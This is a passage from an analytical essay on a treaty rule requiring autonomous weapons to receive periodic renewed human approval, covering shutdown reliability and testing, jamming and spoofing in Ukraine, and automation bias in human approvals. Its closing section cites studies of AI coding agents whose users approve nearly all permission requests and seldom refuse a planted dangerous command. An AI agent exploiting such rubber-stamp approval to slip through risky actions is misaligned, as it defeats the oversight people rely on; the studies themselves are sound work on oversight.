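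The cause of that lost link does not seem to be public. The U.S. Air Force promised an investigation in *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*, but Drone Wars UK cites only a press report for this crash, while citing Air Force investigations for many others. The Register reports that the aircraft also failed to follow its safety protocols. The fighter could stop the drone because there was only one and the jet was within reach, but fighters would be a poor backup for a hundred small munitions.

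In June 2021, another Reaper crashed while following its programmed response. AFSOC, the Air Force's special operations command, reports that the aircraft lost its link on the runway because a crew had powered up another aircraft too close to the ground antenna. Its software continues a take-off by itself if the aircraft is moving faster than 50 knots and detects no signal from the ground. The pilot had been correcting a pull to the left but could not do so without the link. The Reaper ran off the runway, hit a sign and burned, which cost about $18 million. Continuing may well be the right response a few seconds later, once the aircraft is in the air, so a safe state may have to change within a single flight.

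Sometimes nobody can confirm a weapon's state. Four Predators armed with Hellfire missiles vanished over Afghanistan after losing their satellite links and transponder signals, according to The Washington Post's *Over Afghanistan, drones that vanished without a trace*. They presumably crashed, and somebody could find the missiles. When American forces know where a drone is, they may destroy what remains. In April 2012 a crew deliberately flew a Predator whose engine had failed into a mountain. The wreck was largely intact, and an Army team destroyed it and its missile, according to the Associated Press' *Engine failure led USAF to crash drone on purpose* (2012).

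### Failed and unintended shutdowns

To make failed shutdowns rarer, designers often have to accept more unintended ones. Suppose a drone has a shutdown device that fails to work in 1% of approval lapses and shuts the drone down by mistake on 1% of missions. If the designer adds a second or third device, and all of them fail independently, the rates of both kinds of failure depend on how the devices are connected.

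| Arrangement | Failed shutdowns | Unintended shutdowns |
|---|---|---|
| One device | 1% | 1% |
| Two devices, either can stop the weapon | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Two devices, both must agree to stop it | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Three devices, any two must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |

A second device makes one error a hundred times rarer and the other about twice as common. A third device makes both errors rarer but adds weight and cost, which matter more on a small drone than on a rocket.

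Test ranges already use a timer that does the same job as a lapse in approval, although the signal it monitors is not a renewed human approval. Under the Range Commanders Council standard, a vehicle may carry a fail-safe that ends the flight if a particular radio signal disappears for longer than a set time. Designers may link two of these fail-safes so that neither acts until both have detected a problem, which prevents one broken receiver from destroying a healthy missile. But the link must not block a deliberate termination command.

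The standard is stricter about failed shutdowns than unintended ones. With a few exceptions, such as antennas, no single fault may prevent the system from ending the flight. A single fault may end a flight by mistake if this endangers nobody and the organisation flying the vehicle formally accepts the risk to its mission. That is reasonable on a range, where an unintended shutdown destroys a missile but a failed one could kill people in a nearby town. The crew of a ship's gun might consider an unintended shutdown worse. A treaty that set one limit for every weapon would not account for that difference.

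The same trade-off affects how quickly a fail-safe reacts. If a control unit can survive a power cut of one millisecond, the standard recommends that the fail-safe act after half a millisecond, while the unit still works. The fail-safe therefore ends some flights in which power would have returned before the unit failed. A shorter authorisation period has a similar effect, over minutes instead of milliseconds.

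Under the standard, a command system must receive an arming command before it will accept a termination command, which makes accidental termination less likely. The blog Christian Fighter Pilot recounts a Pentagon test report in which a Fire Scout operator's headset wire pressed the space bar and set off the helicopter's self-destruct mechanism, although the blogger thought the headlines about it were sensationalist. Requiring an arming command also gives a genuine termination command one more chance to fail.

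### When one fault disables both control and shutdown

Those percentages hold only if the devices fail independently. Suppose that each of two devices fails once in 1,000 lapses, and that 5% of each one's failures come from a fault that also disables the other. Both will then fail together about once in 20,000 lapses, fifty times as often as if their failures were unrelated. Engineers call failures from a shared fault *common-cause failures*.

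An American Predator drone crashed on 7 January 2016 after its flight computer's memory failed, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2017). The crew could fly the aircraft by radio, and if the link failed, it could follow a stored route called an emergency mission. When the memory failed, the computer reset itself, and the aircraft most likely stopped receiving the crew's commands. The same fault had probably also corrupted the emergency mission, because the Predator headed for the wrong location and altitude and descended until it hit the ground. A permission timer that shared its memory with the targeting software would be exposed to the same kind of fault.

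Backups don't necessarily help. The Predator that its crew crashed in April 2012 had two ignition circuits, but a single failure disabled both, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. According to an accident summary from the U.S. Department of Defense, one Reaper crew disabled a backup themselves when they turned off a modem before landing, which cut the aircraft's link to a second control team. The crew's own link then failed on the final approach, and the Air Force lost the $10.3 million aircraft.

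The Range Commanders Council calls for separation between parts to prevent common-cause failures. Each half of a redundant termination system should have its own power source, cables and connectors. Designers should put the halves as far apart as they can, such as on opposite sides of the vehicle, and mount them at different angles where possible, so that one shock is less likely to break both. The failure of any other system on the vehicle must not stop the termination system from working.

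Software is harder to separate because two identical computers running the same program contain the same mistakes and may fail at the same moment, however far apart they are. The standard suggests an additional circuit that ends the flight if the computers stop processing data normally. It also warns that a communications system may not detect that it has lost the link, in which case the fail-safe never starts. On a weapon, the corresponding fault would be a receiver that keeps treating an old approval as new.

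### How many tests prove a reliability figure

Say that a shutdown device has reliability *R* if it works in a fraction *R* of lapses. The chance that it works *n* times in a row is then *R* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *Rⁿ*. A device that is exactly 99% reliable would pass 299 tests in a row slightly less than 5% of the time. If a device does pass all 299, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that it is at least 99% reliable. For any reliability *R* and confidence *C*, the number of tests without a failure is

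*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*), rounded up.

The table applies this at 95% confidence. The last column assumes that a drone costs $1,000 and that each test destroys one.

| Reliability to prove | Tests with no failures | Failed shutdowns still allowed in 10,000 lapses | Cost of the drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 1,000 | $29,000 |
| 99% | 299 | 100 | $299,000 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 10 | $3.0 million |
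| 99.99% | 29,956 | 1 | $30 million |

Each extra nine of reliability requires about ten times as many tests. If one test fails, the testers need about 4,740 tests in all to prove 99.9% reliability. A device that is exactly 99.9% reliable has only a 5% chance of getting through 2,995 tests without a failure. For a 95% chance of passing, a manufacturer would need a device that fails only about once in 58,000 lapses.

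These tests would measure only failed shutdowns, because in each one the testers withhold approval and see whether the weapon stops. Measuring unintended shutdowns would require a second series of tests, in which the testers keep renewing approval and see whether the weapon keeps operating.

The Range Commanders Council requires a flight termination system to have a predicted reliability of at least 99.9% at 95% confidence. The standard considers this requirement met if the system follows its design rules, its components pass their tests and the whole system passes checks before flight, so manufacturers don't have to prove the figure with 2,995 successful trials. An older American rule for commercial launches, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), set the same figure and required an analysis to support it, including the effects of storage, transport and handling. The 99.9% is therefore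 an engineering prediction. A treaty that used the number would have to specify whether it required a prediction or a count of successful shutdowns, because a prediction could be wrong without anyone noticing.

Testing parts separately can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose a weapon has two shutdown devices, either of which can stop it, and each passes 299 tests. If the devices fail independently, these 598 tests are enough to establish that the pair is about 99.99% reliable, though with somewhat less confidence than the 29,956 tests needed if the pair were tested together. But testing each device alone cannot establish that they fail independently, so it could miss a problem like the Predator's memory fault.

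The formula also assumes that the tests resemble real use. The Pentagon tested self-destructing mines almost 67,000 times, over twenty times as many tests as it takes to prove 99.9% reliability, but the mines still appear to have been less reliable than that in Kuwait.

### Cheap drones and software updates

Direct proof is too expensive for costly aircraft. Predators cost a little under $4 million each, so destroying 2,995 of them would have cost nearly $12 billion. For cheap drones, whether direct proof is affordable depends on how many an army buys. Test drones worth $3 million would add 3% to the cost of an order of 100,000 at $1,000 each, but would cost three times as much as an order of 1,000.

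A test doesn't have to destroy the drone if its safe state is to disarm or land. Testers could let permission lapse thirty times on each of 100 drones with inert warheads. At ten minutes a test, the 3,000 tests would take about 500 hours of work, and the drones would cost $100,000. This would be a good way to find mistakes in the drones' shared design, but it could easily miss a bad batch of solder, because retesting the same 100 drones doesn't check the other 99,900.

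To deal with variation between units, the Range Commanders Council recommends testing every one. Each electronic component goes through ten cycles of heating and cooling to expose early faults, then another eight before it is accepted. Samples of the design go through 24 cycles over a wider range of temperatures. Testing a timer worth a few dollars this way could easily cost more than the timer. The Council's standard also recommends designing electronics to last at least ten years, which a drone that an army expects to lose within weeks hardly needs. The ranges can adapt the requirements to each vehicle, but somebody would have to decide which tests to drop, and an army in a hurry has reason to drop too many.

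Civilian regulators have begun to consider a less demanding standard. Draft guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (Federal Register, 2025) covers "reduced reliability" flight safety systems. It does not address the software in their components, though software is likely to be the part of a drone that changes most often.

Earlier test results may not apply after a software update because they came from a different program. An update meant only to help a drone recognise a new type of tank could also delay the timer or change what happens when a message arrives late. The Fire Scout flew off course because of a mistake in this kind of software interaction. Under the American standard, independent reviewers must check termination software before production, and any later change needs the same checks and approval. An army that updated its drones every month and repeated 2,995 destructive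 tests each time would spend about $36 million a year on test drones alone.

A timer separate from the targeting software would avoid most of this, if it also checked permissions and the monthly updates never changed its program. Earlier tests of the timer would remain valid. After each update, testers would only need to check that the new targeting software could not interfere with the timer, for example by drawing too much power from a shared battery or flooding a shared connection with data.

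## Jamming and the military cost of staying in contact

Even a drone with a reliable timer will lose its permission if approvals cannot reach it. An enemy can block them by *jamming*, or transmitting radio noise strong enough to drown out the real signal at the drone's receiver. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance they travel, and drones over enemy territory are often much closer to a jammer than to their own control station. A drone 20 km from its station and 2 km from a jammer of equal power receives the jammer's signal 100 times as strongly as the station's.

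*Spoofing* replaces the real signal with a false one. False satellite-navigation signals can make a drone miscalculate its position and strike the wrong place, and false commands can make it crash. In *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026), a Ukrainian officer said his unit had for a time sent Russian drones a command to reconnect to their operators. The drones disconnected, failed to reconnect and fell to the ground. Digital signatures on every command would defeat that trick, but they wouldn't help when jamming blocks the real commands.

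### What jamming has done in Ukraine

CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), by Kateryna Bondar, describes two kinds of Russian jamming. Portable equipment protects a valuable target by blocking signals within about 200 to 300 metres, so drones lose contact during their final approach. Larger systems cover much wider areas, including a strip 60 km wide along the border. Ukraine's own jammers also frequently interfere with its drones.

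Front-line operators told Bondar that only about 10% to 15% of missions succeed with small, cheap drones that a pilot steers using video from an onboard camera. Bondar attributes the failures to jamming, pilots' mistakes, moving targets, and hills or buildings that block the radio, so the figure does not show how many drones jamming alone defeats.

Ukrainian companies have responded with software that steers the drone through its final approach. Once the pilot picks a target on the screen and flips a switch, the drone no longer needs a link. Bondar's interviewees agreed that this raises the success rate from about 10–20% to 70–80%, though some of them make the software. A pilot in Ukraine's 110th Mechanized Brigade, however, told Euromaidan Press that the AI targeting his unit had tested was "still raw, unfinished tech" and handled moving targets badly.

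Even a smaller improvement would pay for itself. According to CSIS, an army may need eight or nine ordinary drones to hit one target, but only one or two with the software. An ordinary drone can cost as little as $350, according to the Kyiv Independent, and one company's guidance module costs $50 to $100. At those prices, each hit would cost about $3,000 without the software and at most $900 with it. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it built that year.

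The other response keeps the pilot in control. A fibre-optic drone unrolls a thin glass cable that carries its commands and video, so jammers can't block them. These drones now make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables*. The Kyiv Independent describes Ukraine as far less reliant on cable than Russia, so the National Guard may not be typical of Ukrainian forces. The price of a 50 km spool of cable has risen from about $300 to about $2,500, which is seven times the price of a cheap radio-controlled drone.

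### The incentive to remove the link

Both responses leave the choice of target to a person, but jamming also gives an advantage to armies that remove that person. On 2 December 2026, Russian drones struck central Kyiv in attacks that killed at least nine people in and around the capital. Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to Ukraine's president, said Ukrainian jammers now protect the city against attack drones that rely on satellite navigation or radio control. In UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine's Electronic Warfare Defenses Can't Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*, he says the drones that still get through guide themselves and hit the city practically "at random".

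In this case, jamming stopped only the drones that people could steer. According to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, some Russian designs can also find, select and strike targets without an operator, which would make them autonomous weapons under the Geneva definition. As of March 2025, CSIS had found no fully autonomous systems on the battlefield in Ukraine (Bondar, 2025).

Alexander Blanchard of the peace research institute SIPRI gives the general reason for the trend in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*. Autonomous weapons can in theory work without a constant link, so armies can use them where an ordinary drone would lose its signal. A rule requiring renewed approval would remove part of that advantage, and most of it where jamming is heaviest.

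Some equipment already does the opposite of what such a rule would require. VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian targeting system, has a cruise-control mode for crossing jammed areas. The pilot switches it on when interference begins, and the drone holds its height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area. The system also requires a PIN before each mission, so captured drones are less useful to the enemy. This human permission is required only before the mission, when jamming can't block it.

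Renewing approval requires a much lower data rate than flying by remote control. A pilot's steering commands might take 20,000 bits a second. A signed permission might be 1,600 bits long and could take a minute to arrive, or about 27 bits a second. With the same transmitter, each bit of the permission would carry about 750 times as much energy as each bit of the steering commands. In principle, the permission could get past a jammer whose signal was 100 times as strong as the station's, although steering commands could not. It would still fail 200 metres from that jammer, where the jammer's signal would be 10,000 times as strong as the station's, but a drone doesn't need to renew its permission during its final dive.

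The officer also needs to see what is on the road before approving another attack. One compressed photograph might take 400,000 bits, 250 times as much as the permission. The photograph travels from the drone to the officer, whose receiver is usually further from enemy jammers, but it is still likely to be harder to get through. Under heavy jamming, an officer might therefore be able to renew a drone's permission but not see what it was about to attack.

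### Outlasting the authorisation period

The earlier estimates of unintended shutdowns assumed that messages fail independently, but an enemy would try to make them all fail together.

Suppose an army has 100 drones over one district, each with a 30-minute approval period, and the crews renew approval every ten minutes at staggered times. The enemy starts jamming the whole district at noon. Every drone has between 20 and 30 minutes left, so the jamming appears to have no effect for the first 20 minutes. By 12:25 half the drones can no longer attack, and by 12:30 none can. The enemy could time its advance for 12:30. With a 60-minute period, it would need to jam for an hour, which would give the army more time to locate the jammer from its transmissions and destroy it.

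The enemy may not need to jam continuously. If it knows when the crews send approvals, it can jam only for those few seconds. Crews should therefore send approvals at irregular times.

An enemy can also exploit the safe state. When some Russian drones lose contact, they turn back towards the last place where they had a stable signal. The officer interviewed by Laichter and Moroziuk said his unit jams such a drone until it turns round, stops jamming until it comes forward again, and repeats this until the drone runs out of fuel. If drones landed intact whenever their permission lapsed, an enemy with a strong jammer could collect them.

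Weapons can also lose contact all at once without jamming. In August 2025 a worldwide failure of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, left two dozen uncrewed US Navy boats drifting off California during a test. NDTV's *Starlink Outage Hitting US Drone Tests Exposes Pentagon Dependence On SpaceX* reports that the failure halted operations for almost an hour. If the boats had been armed and had needed new approval through Starlink every 30 minutes, all of them would have shut down, but none would have if each approval had lasted two hours and been renewed frequently.

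### Remedies and what they give up

The simplest defence against jamming is to make each permission last longer. Suppose a drone flies at 150 km/h across a jammed strip 60 km wide, like the one along the Russian border. The crossing takes 24 minutes. If its crew renews a 30-minute permission every ten minutes, the drone enters the strip with 20 to 30 minutes left, so the permission will sometimes lapse before the drone reaches the other side. A 60-minute permission would be enough. But a longer permission also gives a faulty drone that nobody can reach time to make more strikes, unless the number of engagements is limited.

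*Authority loaded before launch.* Jamming can't block permission loaded in advance for the whole mission, but no human renews that permission during the mission. A crew might load six one-hour permissions and call this periodic approval, but a drone that can use them all without further human contact in effect has a single six-hour permission. A treaty would need to rule this out explicitly.

*Nearby operators.* Halving the distance between the operator and the drone makes the operator's signal four times as strong. It also puts the operator within easier reach of enemy fire, so this is the remedy most likely to get soldiers killed. Russia's Rubicon units hunt Ukrainian drone operators, according to Forces News's summary of a report by the British defence think tank RUSI. Ukraine's military wants to get its people out of direct combat, so it would resist a rule that moved them closer to the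 front.

Radio links to low-flying drones often fail because the ground blocks the signal, but a relay aircraft can extend their range. Over flat land, a station with an antenna 4 metres above the ground can reach a drone flying at 10 metres out to about 21 km. An aircraft at 1,000 metres could relay the signal to that drone from more than 140 km away. If the enemy shot down the aircraft, every drone that depended on it would lose contact at the same time.

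A *mesh network*, in which each drone passes messages to its neighbours, does not depend on a single aircraft. It suits renewal because the messages are short, and signatures prevent a captured drone from changing the permissions it passes on. The Institute for the Study of War reports that since late 2025 Russia has used mesh networks for long-range drones and improved the larger "mothership" drones that support them. KSE Institute (2025) describes similar networks in Ukraine, along with antennas that aim a signal in one direction. Neither the networks nor the antennas help if the enemy can jam the whole area between the drones and their crews.

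A satellite link can reach a drone far beyond the front line, but the satellite operator can cut it off. After Ukraine showed SpaceX evidence that Russian strike drones were using Starlink, the company disabled every unregistered terminal across the front in February 2026. DroneXL (2026) reported that Russian battlefield communications collapsed within hours. The Institute for the Study of War, however, judged that the block had already weakened Russian attacks on distant supply lines but would probably not stop those closer to the front.

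Ukraine has had similar trouble with Starshield, SpaceX's service for governments and armies. Ravid (2026) reports in *Zelensky says Musk-owned satellite system throttled again* that a Ukrainian official in November 2026 described restrictions that grew from 10% on the first day to 50% on the second and made all missions fail on the third. A Ukrainian diplomat said the link shut down when a drone flew faster than 100 miles per hour. A drone chasing a jet-powered target would fail under that limit, but a patrolling drone could have slowed down to receive its approval.

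The official's 100% figure probably did not apply to every kind of flight. Soldiers interviewed a few days later for *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026) said the restrictions could slow them down and make their work harder. President Zelensky said SpaceX had denied imposing any restrictions and blamed a technical problem, but he did not believe this explanation. A mission's location can matter as well as its speed. Fortune (2026) reports that SpaceX has allowed Ukraine to use ordinary Starlink on Ukrainian territory but restricted its use inside Russia.

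Satellite links can also be overloaded or physically attacked. During US Navy tests in April 2025, the Navy had trouble controlling several boats and drones at once through Starlink because they needed so much data, according to Marine Link. Short approvals would add very little to that load. Physical attack is a more serious danger. Intelligence agencies suspect Russia is developing a weapon that would release clouds of tiny pellets against Starlink satellites, according to PBS. Such a weapon could cut off every drone that relied on the network.

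A powerful transmitter could broadcast signed messages that only extend weapons' permission to operate, and the weapons would stay hidden by never replying. But headquarters would not know where a weapon was, what it had attacked or whether it had received the message. Jamming could still block the extension, and the weapon would then stop when its current permission ran out.

A weapon can be designed to continue until it receives a signed broadcast ordering it to stop. An enemy cannot disarm it by jamming, and has little reason to block an order that would spare its own troops, although jamming aimed at something else could block the order by accident. This design alone does not provide re-authorisation, because a weapon that nobody can reach keeps going. Adding a fixed time limit would solve that problem. For example, a drone could take off with permission to operate for six hours and listen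 throughout for a cancellation. Its commander could usually stop it early, and jamming could not shut it down early or keep it going after six hours.

None of these remedies is likely to stay as effective for long. Russian guided bombs became much more accurate in 2026 despite Ukrainian jamming, according to Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026). Thomas Withington, an electronic-warfare analyst at RUSI, told Laichter and Moroziuk that "any advantage you get is temporary". A treaty that specified one type of link, or set a time period based on the jammers of 2026, would soon be out of date.

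### Twenty minutes, a day and three months

How much a renewal rule reduces a weapon's military usefulness depends mostly on how long the weapon operates. The periods in this table are examples chosen to suit each mission.

| Mission | Authorisation period | Fewest renewals after launch | How long an enemy must block approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-minute strike | 30 minutes | 0 | Blocking has no effect |
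| 24-hour patrol | 1 hour | 23 | Up to 1 hour |
| 90-day underwater mission | 1 week | 12 | Up to 1 week |

If approval lasts half an hour, a munition on a 20-minute strike needs no renewal after launch, so jamming cannot make its approval lapse. The rule also does little good in this case, beyond ensuring that a munition that strays or lands unexploded can't attack anyone after the half hour ends. If the treaty set the period at ten minutes, the munition would need a renewal in flight, possibly over the most heavily jammed ground, so a sensible rule would set a period longer than the typical short strike.

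A day-long patrol is harder but looks possible. In a 2024 demonstration, Ukrainian forces launched a V-BAT, an American reconnaissance drone that can fly for eight to ten hours, from about 40 km behind the front. It flew another 95 km into contested territory and sent back the position of a Russian air-defence battery, which Ukrainian rockets then struck. The drone had earlier passed a test against seven powerful jammers. This was only one mission, with the manufacturer's engineers on hand, but it suggests that a well-equipped aircraft can stay in contact through serious jamming. Sending back coordinates is about as demanding on the communications link as receiving a permission.

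If the link does fail, the patrolling drone can fly back to where the link works. Retreating 20 km at 100 km/h and then returning would take 24 minutes. A drone that had to do this every hour would lose 40% of its patrol time, while one that had to do it every three hours would lose about 13%. These losses matter, but an army could reduce them by flying more drones in turn.

The months-long underwater mission is the hardest of the three. Navies already broadcast to submerged submarines on very low radio frequencies, but these signals penetrate a few tens of metres of seawater at most. To receive each renewal, the vehicle would have to rise towards the surface, where an enemy is more likely to find it. A 1,600-bit permission would take only 32 seconds to receive at 50 bits a second. But if each ascent carried a 0.5% risk of detection, the total risk from daily renewals over 90 days would be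 about 36%. Weekly renewals would cut it to about 6%, but a vehicle with a week's permission could go on attacking for days after a war had ended.

If human approval lapses, an underwater vehicle could lock its weapons and keep patrolling and listening until it can next make contact. This would be a better safe state than surfacing or sinking itself. The navy would keep the vehicle but temporarily lose the ability to attack with it.

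### Whether armies would accept the rule in a major war

Military planners could object that no army fighting for its survival would accept these limits. Contact with weapons is least reliable in a war between well-equipped enemies, which is when a state most needs its weapons to work. A side that obeys the rule lets its opponent disarm its drones by jamming them, while an opponent that ignores the rule doesn't have this weakness. The United States made a related point in Geneva, saying that deactivating a weapon is sometimes not feasible.

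Defenders of the rule can reply that it would hardly hamper most of the drones now flying in Ukraine. These drones fly short missions, and a pilot usually chooses the target, so many of them are not autonomous weapons. A long-range drone sent to hit a particular refinery is not one either, even if it flies for hours without contact, because a person selected the refinery before launch. Air-defence guns can receive approval by cable. The rule would therefore mainly hamper weapons that search for their own targets for hours or months. These weapons cause the most concern because nobody may have checked the situation since launch.

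The reply is less convincing for the Russian drones that reached Kyiv in December. If drones like these select their own targets and fly for longer than the authorisation period, a renewal rule would require approvals to reach them in flight, perhaps through the jamming they were designed to withstand. Russia would have to give up much of what makes them useful. A government at war would be least willing to follow the rule in cases like this, where it would do the most good.

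Staying in contact will probably become a greater military disadvantage as the software improves. Ukraine's National Guard has moved heavily to fibre-optic cable, which suggests that armies will accept considerable drawbacks to keep a pilot in contact while the pilot still does the job better. Once a drone can find moving targets as well as a person can, the cable and the radio become extra weight. States would therefore give up less by agreeing to require renewed human approval now than later.

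Long underwater patrols remain the hardest case in wartime. But navies also send vehicles on patrol in peacetime, when a week without permission to attack does them little harm and a mistaken attack could start a war. A treaty could require frequent renewal in peacetime and allow longer gaps between renewals, up to a fixed maximum, once fighting begins.

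## Whether renewing approval is a real human decision

An approval may reach a drone on time even though the officer who sent it pressed the button without looking at anything. The renewal would then show only that somebody was at the control station. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes this happening with the US Army's Patriot air-defence system, which he worked on as an engineering psychologist for more than 35 years. Officials insisted that Patriot was under "positive human control" even when that meant little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station".

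### What the officer needs

To make a real decision, an officer needs a recent picture of the road, a record of what the drone has attacked, and a clear statement of what the approval would allow. Permission prompts in software often leave out that statement. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's computer. It found that prompts showed the command to be run but not what it would do to the user's files. A screen that reads "Renew drone 14?" would have the same fault. In 80 of the reports, users had let the agent do everything without asking.

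The officer also needs enough time to study the picture, and permission to say no. A lieutenant who must explain every lapsed patrol to a colonel, but never a renewal, will tend to renew. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny, which for a drone unit might mean not ranking officers by hours of patrol. The weapon should also stop if the officer does nothing, so that an unsure officer can wait.

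### Eighteen seconds each

If one officer supervises 100 weapons with 30-minute authorisation periods, each weapon needs two approvals an hour. That makes 200 approvals an hour, or one every 18 seconds. The table assumes that the officer does nothing else and that the renewals are evenly spaced.

| Weapons per officer | Authorisation period | Approvals an hour | Time for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 minutes | 200 | 18 seconds |
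| 100 | 2 hours | 50 | 72 seconds |
| 20 | 30 minutes | 40 | 90 seconds |
| 10 | 30 minutes | 20 | 3 minutes |
| 10 | 2 hours | 5 | 12 minutes |

In practice, renewals would often bunch together. If a unit launched all 100 drones within ten minutes, their permissions would expire over a ten-minute span, leaving six seconds for each decision and then 20 minutes with none to make. Renewing every ten minutes to protect against lost messages would also cut the time to six seconds if each renewal needed a new decision.

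If a proper check takes two minutes, 200 approvals an hour require 400 minutes of work, so the unit needs seven officers at a time, or 21 to cover a day in eight-hour shifts. That is a substantial burden for an army that bought autonomous weapons partly to reduce staffing.

### Approving in groups

An officer could instead approve the 100 drones in ten groups of ten. That leaves 20 approvals an hour and three minutes for each. If all ten drones in a group are watching the same stretch of road, this saves time, because the officer can check once for the whole group whether refugees have arrived. If they are over ten different villages, the officer still has ten places to check and 18 seconds for each.

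A US military field exercise at Fort Campbell in November 2021 shows that one person can give orders to 100 robots, but not that one person can judge what those robots are about to attack. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes how one commander at a time, wearing a virtual-reality headset, gave a swarm of ground robots and small drones orders such as "surveil this building", and software chose which robots would go. Only 3.2% of 12,181 estimates of the commander's workload indicated overload. But only two commanders took part, and printed tags that the robots' cameras could easily read stood in for enemies and civilians.

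An officer who renews approval for a group of drones at once can also miss a single bad target. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* describes a pilot who receives a list of targets from a drone and, in the rush, overlooks a civilian aircraft that the drone has wrongly marked as a threat. Even an officer who notices such a mistake may hesitate to refuse if that means grounding nine other drones. The screen should at least let the officer remove one drone from the group and renew the rest.

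### How readily people accept a machine's advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine's suggestion more than its reliability justifies. The opposite error, *algorithm aversion*, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Each person saw ten aircraft for seven or ten seconds each. After giving an answer, they usually received a recommendation, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, that was right or wrong at random. People changed their answer after 23% of recommendations. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20% among people who knew least about AI, 25% among those who knew a little more, and 16% among those who knew most.

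These figures measure how often participants changed their answers, and changing an answer is sometimes right. The participants also did little better than chance in practice rounds, correctly identifying an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five when guessing would have got 2.5, so they had good reason to take advice.

Future officers did better on the same test. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, tested in May 2025, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Those figures include trials in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The cadets had scored much higher during practice, 77%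 against 52%, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

Both groups also rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, according to the study, but this figure is doubtful. The researchers may have counted every easy round with AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer, since the number of trials roughly matches that count. If so, the study overstates how often people reject good advice and understates how often they give in to bad advice.

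Two other experiments came closer to life-and-death decisions. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) had people distinguish enemy fighters from civilians in a simulation, and participants reversed their decisions when an AI randomly disagreed with them. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) had 62 American cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser, then choose how to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' lives in an imaginary war. Thirty cadets changed their answer after the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, and 28 of those 30 changed it again after the opposite advice. The robot and the human were equally persuasive, so this is evidence that officers follow advisers in general rather than machines in particular.

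None of these experiments tested an officer renewing the same permission repeatedly. In the aircraft tests, people also gave their own answer before they saw the machine's. A drone operator would usually see the drone's label first, which probably makes it harder to form an independent view.

### Patriot in 2003

Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises it, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, a Patriot battery protecting an airfield in northern Kuwait shot down a British Tornado on 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, killing its two crew. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar.

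Commanders then wanted a second look before any launch, so they put the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. When radar interference produced a false missile track, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley explains that the officer only wanted to prepare. But because the system was in automatic mode, the order allowed it to fire, and an interceptor hit a US Navy F-18, killing the pilot. The additional human step failed because the officer did not know, or did not remember, that the order would let the system fire.

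The crews also had little chance of spotting a mistake. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 friendly sorties and nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in 30 days, SpaceNews reported. If Patriot had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones. Yet the Board found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The equipment for identifying friendly aircraft "performed very poorly", according to MIT Technology Review, and the batteries had little or no contact with the radar planes tracking those aircraft.

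Army researchers identified automation bias as a contributing cause, but Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* notes that they were careful not to blame the crews too much. This seems fair, because a person who has only the machine's information and has learned to trust it will usually agree with it. Human judgement is not always better than the machine's. According to Kahn and colleagues, when the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian and the crew overrode it.

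### Whether stopping by default helps

Under a renewal rule, the weapon stops if nobody acts, which is the reverse of Patriot's automatic mode. This is an improvement, and it doesn't depend on anyone's attention. If the officer is asleep, dead or busy with 40 other drones, the drone loses its permission.

Stopping the weapon when the officer doesn't respond does not make the officer more attentive when pressing "yes". The best data on this come from programming. In manual mode, a coding assistant sold by the AI company Anthropic cannot run certain commands until the user approves them, so it also stops if the user doesn't respond. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous one, and only 13.6% of testers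 refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An officer with 200 approvals an hour would reach 50 in 15 minutes.

Anthropic was promoting an automated replacement for these requests, and its testers were not working on their own projects. An officer who might kill civilians would presumably take more care, so the 5% is a reason for concern but doesn't predict how officers would perform. The decline during a session is harder to dismiss, since boredom affects careful people too.

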